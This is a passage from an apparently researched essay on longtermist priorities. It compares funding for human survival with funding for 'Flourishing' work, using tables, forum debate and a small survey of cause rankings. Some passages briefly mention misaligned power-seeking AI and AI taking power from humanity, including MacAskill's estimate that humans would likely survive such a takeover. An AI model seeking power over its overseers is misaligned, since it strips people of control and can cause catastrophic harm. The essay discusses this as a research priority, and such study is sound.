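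Parts of Flourishing have some latent demand. Most people would hate to live under a dictatorship, and *The Basic Case for Better Futures* acknowledges a strong desire to prevent one. But a popular cause can contain neglected problems. Although many people worry about autocracy, very few study how to stop someone from using AI to carry out a military coup.

It is less certain that people's desire to survive will turn into spending. MacAskill argued in his announcement that people want to live so badly that existential risk can be high only if there is some major failure of rationality. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* that such failures are normal whenever a problem requires foresight. People spend more on their local sports team than on research into ageing, which kills nearly everyone who lives long enough.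 MacAskill answered that dying within ten years is different, and that people will pay huge amounts to avoid it.

Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that no individual has to be irrational if companies are racing each other. This is the more serious problem for the forecast, because free-riding and racing could keep survival work underfunded for years after everyone understood the danger. The work would then be less crowded than MacAskill and Trammell expect.

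### Whether the work would succeed

MacAskill and Trammell consider tractability, meaning how much progress more effort would produce, the weakest part of their case. Latent demand counts against them because, if people would pay for survival once they understood the risk, a small campaign could raise a lot of money. A $10 million campaign with a 1 in 10 chance of turning a thousandth of that $3.3 trillion into spending would raise $330 million on average, or $33 for every dollar spent. Someone campaigning for good governance of distant galaxies would first have to persuade people to care about it.

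Some Flourishing work would also meet active opposition. People may not want to give AI systems rights that leave humans with less money or power, even if they should. A single country can stockpile respirators, but rules for space or for the treatment of AI systems usually need laws, and often treaties. A reader of *Against Maxipok* similarly argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last.

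It can also be hard to tell which measures would help. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated extinction and the quality of the future during *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025. According to a post from that week, people kept asking what anyone could do to make the future better. Ben West, commenting on MacAskill's announcement, gave the example of legal rights for AI systems. These rights might protect vast numbers of digital minds from harm, but those minds could then outnumber humans and quickly take power from them. West thought preventing extinction was often among the safest ways to improve the future. MacAskill agreed that any particular measure might fail or backfire.

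Finally, the work may come too late. AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop. MacAskill and Trammell wrote in August 2025 that the areas they consider most neglected look more promising if AI that matches human abilities is at least three years away. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, most organisations that longtermists could found now would barely have started by then. Ord's median of 2038 would leave them enough time.

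MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than Surviving. The table shows how this affects the ranking, using the scale ratio of 36 and assuming logarithmic returns. Survival spending is set at $2 billion a year, slightly more than donors expect to give to AI risk in 2026. Spending on Flourishing is then $200 million a year if it is 10 times more neglected, and $20 million if it is 100 times more neglected.

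| Flourishing is less tractable by a factor of | Value of its next dollar, relative to survival, if it gets $200 million | If it gets $20 million | Flourishing spending at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 360 | $7.2 billion |
| 100 | 3.6 | 36 | $720 million |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 3.6 | $72 million |
| 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.36 | $7.2 million |

By their own estimates, the next dollar does at least 3.6 times as much good if it goes to Flourishing, a much stronger result than their stated conclusion that the two are "at least in the same ballpark". If tractability is 1,000 times lower, the answer depends on how neglected Flourishing is, and at 10,000 times lower, survival is the better use of the dollar in both cases.

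An example shows how optimistic the first row is. Suppose doubling the $2 billion for survival would remove a tenth of the risk. If Flourishing is 10 times less tractable, doubling a $20 million budget would close 1 per cent of its shortfall and raise F by 0.9 points. So an extra $20 million a year would do 3.6 times as much for the long-run future as an extra $2 billion spent on survival.

MacAskill and Trammell argue that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of about 100. If each doubling of effort solves 10 per cent of a typical problem, it solves only 1 per cent of a problem ten times harder. Solving 10 per cent of the harder problem would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original effort. A problem ten times easier than the typical one would be solved by a single doubling, so few important problems that easy can remain. They add that nobody can be confident a problem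 is hopeless when hardly anyone has tried to solve it.

This reasoning covers how hard it is to make progress, but the progress also has to last. A good law on the rights of AI systems does little for the distant future if a later government repeals it. If there is a 99 per cent chance that later events will undo the work, its expected value falls by another factor of 100. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade within years, and especially over centuries, though extinction is the obvious exception.

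Advanced AI might change that. *Against Maxipok* suggests that AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely, and that the first groups to settle other star systems might be able to defend them for good. Hutchinson adds that dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, which would no longer happen if technology made people immortal. But she also notes that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and a great deal of it may arrive soon.

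MacAskill and Trammell draw most hope from the history of AI safety. They were very sceptical of the field when two small institutes were almost the only places to work on AI takeover, but there are now dozens of organisations. They propose to start, as AI safety researchers did, with "baby" versions of later problems. For example, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for everything further away.

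Even if MacAskill and Trammell are right, longtermists could not usefully move billions of dollars at once. The most valuable early work is research and starting new organisations, and they advise many people to build up skills or savings until there is more to do. They think money from other donors could be especially useful, because Coefficient Giving would not want to fund many of these areas.

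### Other places to move effort

Another option for longtermists who want to leave crowded survival work is to protect humanity in later centuries. Michael Dickens, who writes about where donors should give, has argued for this. If the risk of extinction is 50 per cent every century, humanity lasts two centuries on average. At 25 per cent it lasts four, and at 12.5 per cent it lasts eight, so each halving of the risk adds more time than the one before. But most current work, such as work on a disarmament treaty, probably lowers the risk for only a few decades. Dickens therefore suggests reforming institutions so that governments keep the risk low permanently.

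One reader objected that a constant risk this high gives humanity practically no chance of lasting a million years. If civilisation has a reasonable chance of reaching a permanently safe state, most of the long-term value is in the worlds where it does, and getting through the present danger matters most. The disagreement is about how much of the risk lies beyond this century. The table shows how much each of two projects would add to humanity's chance of surviving both this century and the period after it.

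| Risk this century | Risk in all later centuries | Gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Gain from cutting the later risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1 points | 8.1 points |

The first row uses Ord's estimates, under which the projects are equally valuable. The choice then depends on which is easier, and we know far more about this century's dangers. Dickens offered the numbers in the second row as a case that favours reform, though he did not think them likely. He gave only a 1 in 3 chance that a further dollar does more good when spent on long-term risk, and the same chance that institutional reform is the best way to reduce that risk.

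MacAskill and Trammell set this option aside by assuming that nobody can affect survival in later centuries. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* argues in a footnote that dropping this assumption would strengthen their case, because work on survival in later centuries would look more like work on Flourishing than like today's survival work. Wiser institutions would plausibly help with both survival and Flourishing.

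In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) consider a wider range of options. Minimal longtermism calls for a fairly modest shift of resources towards reducing a few technological risks, for the sake of the far future. Expansive longtermism holds that there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, that the far future matters in nearly every decision, and that this would remain true even if most of the world's income were spent on improving it. They think the standard arguments support only the minimal version. The table gives their tentative view of the alternatives to direct work on technological risks.

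| Option | How it might help the far future | Greaves and Tarsney's view |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk indirectly | Better forecasting, for example, or fewer wars between great powers | Highly plausible for some measures, though many already get plenty of attention |
| Patient philanthropy | Investments grow until later altruists spend them | Very plausible, because few funders wait that long |
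| Faster economic growth | Everyone later is richer | Unconvincing, because extra wealth eventually adds little |
| Space settlement | Galaxies move out of reach every year, so starting sooner means reaching more of them | Plausible |
| Better values and political institutions | The world may settle permanently into one arrangement | Very uncertain, because the field is crowded and improvements may not last |

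Much of the Flourishing agenda belongs in the last row, which Greaves and Tarsney doubt most. People have tried to change values and institutions for thousands of years, in hundreds of conflicting directions, and Greaves and Tarsney see no clear way to make improvements permanent. Forethought answers that AI may soon provide a way to do this.

They also ask how much money longtermists could direct well before it would do more good elsewhere. They suppose that the world spends 0.001 per cent of its income, or about $1 billion a year, on existential risk, and compare the next dollar with a dollar given to people who live on $500 a year. Sharing out 4 per cent of world income equally would give everyone about $500. If returns are logarithmic and the next dollar does R times as much good when spent on existential risk, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is

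R × 0.00001 / 0.04 = R / 4,000

| R | Best share of world income for reducing existential risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 71% |

Greaves and Tarsney calculate the first and last rows, and report that some longtermists believe R is 10 or less while others believe it is 10,000 or more. In the last row, each person would have about $3,570 a year to live on. Greaves and Tarsney doubt that any real society would tolerate a programme that left people with little healthcare or leisure, because it would lead to burnout and conflict.

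Even the assumptions in the lowest row justify spending about $250 billion a year, far more than donors and governments are about to spend on AI risk. If these assumptions are roughly right, good survival work will not run out any time soon, even as budgets rise. Longtermists would then have reason to move effort away from survival only if they had found something better to work on.

### How far longtermists have already moved

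Hutchinson says that ten years ago, longtermists very often focused on events that would kill everyone. She thinks they now more often work on dangers that most people would survive, especially the concentration of extreme power in a few hands. She bases this mainly on her own impression.

MacAskill replied with results from a survey he ran in February 2026 at a summit on existential security. He asked people there where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. Only 16 answered, and he warned that they may not have been typical.

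| Rank | Cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | People using AI to concentrate power |
| 2 | Misaligned AI that seeks power |
| 3= | AI's effect on knowledge, coordination and decisions |
| 3= | Governance after AI matches human abilities |
| 5 | Biological risk |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | The wellbeing and rights of AI systems |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate) |
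| 9 | Space governance |

MacAskill had encouraged the change. His October 2025 essay, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, set the movement's five main cause areas beside an illustrative list of sixteen. Most of the additions concerned life after advanced AI. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) writes that the Forethought essays dramatically changed his mind about what to prioritise, though he now works for Forethought and so is not a typical reader.

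Hutchinson gives three reasons why the shift might be justified. AI systems understand human goals better than many people expected, which makes accidental extinction seem less likely. AI has progressed fast enough to outpace governments, but slowly enough for ambitious people to see what it could do for them and make plans. She also thinks the US government has become less respectful of limits on its power and more opposed to safety laws.

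She also suspects some of the causes have little to do with the evidence. The turmoil on OpenAI's board made AI companies' pursuit of power vivid, even to people who already understood it in theory. American politics has become more tribal, which makes protecting democracy feel urgent. AI safety has also attracted people with no special interest in the distant future, which gives longtermists a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to stress a danger these new allies find more believable than extinction. She now gives somewhat more weight to risks other than extinction, but worries she is just following the crowd.

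Some of the apparent change may reflect who still uses the word "longtermist". Jordan Arel, one of the commenters, suggested that people who work on extinction stopped calling themselves longtermists when the label became a liability, while those who care about the quality of the future kept it. Tobias Häberli agreed that priorities had shifted over the past two years, but he thought the movement had been unusually preoccupied with extinction just before that. He remembered more discussion of positive visions of the future a decade ago.

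MacAskill's own explanation is that AI safety was never mainly about extinction. He thinks that if AI takes power from humanity, humans will more likely than not still exist after 2100, because keeping some people alive would take almost none of an AI's resources. He tentatively puts the chance at 80 per cent or more. He puts the chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars below 1 per cent, and the chance of one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation above 50 per cent. Other commenters thought he was too confident that humans would survive a takeover. If he is right, a government that counts only expected deaths may have less reason to pay for AI safety than Shulman and Thornley assumed, though its citizens would presumably also pay a lot to keep humans in charge.

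Neglectedness explains only part of this shift. Concentrated power, the top-ranked cause, is among the parts of Flourishing that ordinary people already fear, and governments and voters who care nothing for the distant future could fund work on it. Space governance, a standard example of a problem that nobody else will pay for, came last. Spending has changed less than opinion. MacAskill estimates that effective altruists and the AI safety community still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing people from using AI to seize extreme power.
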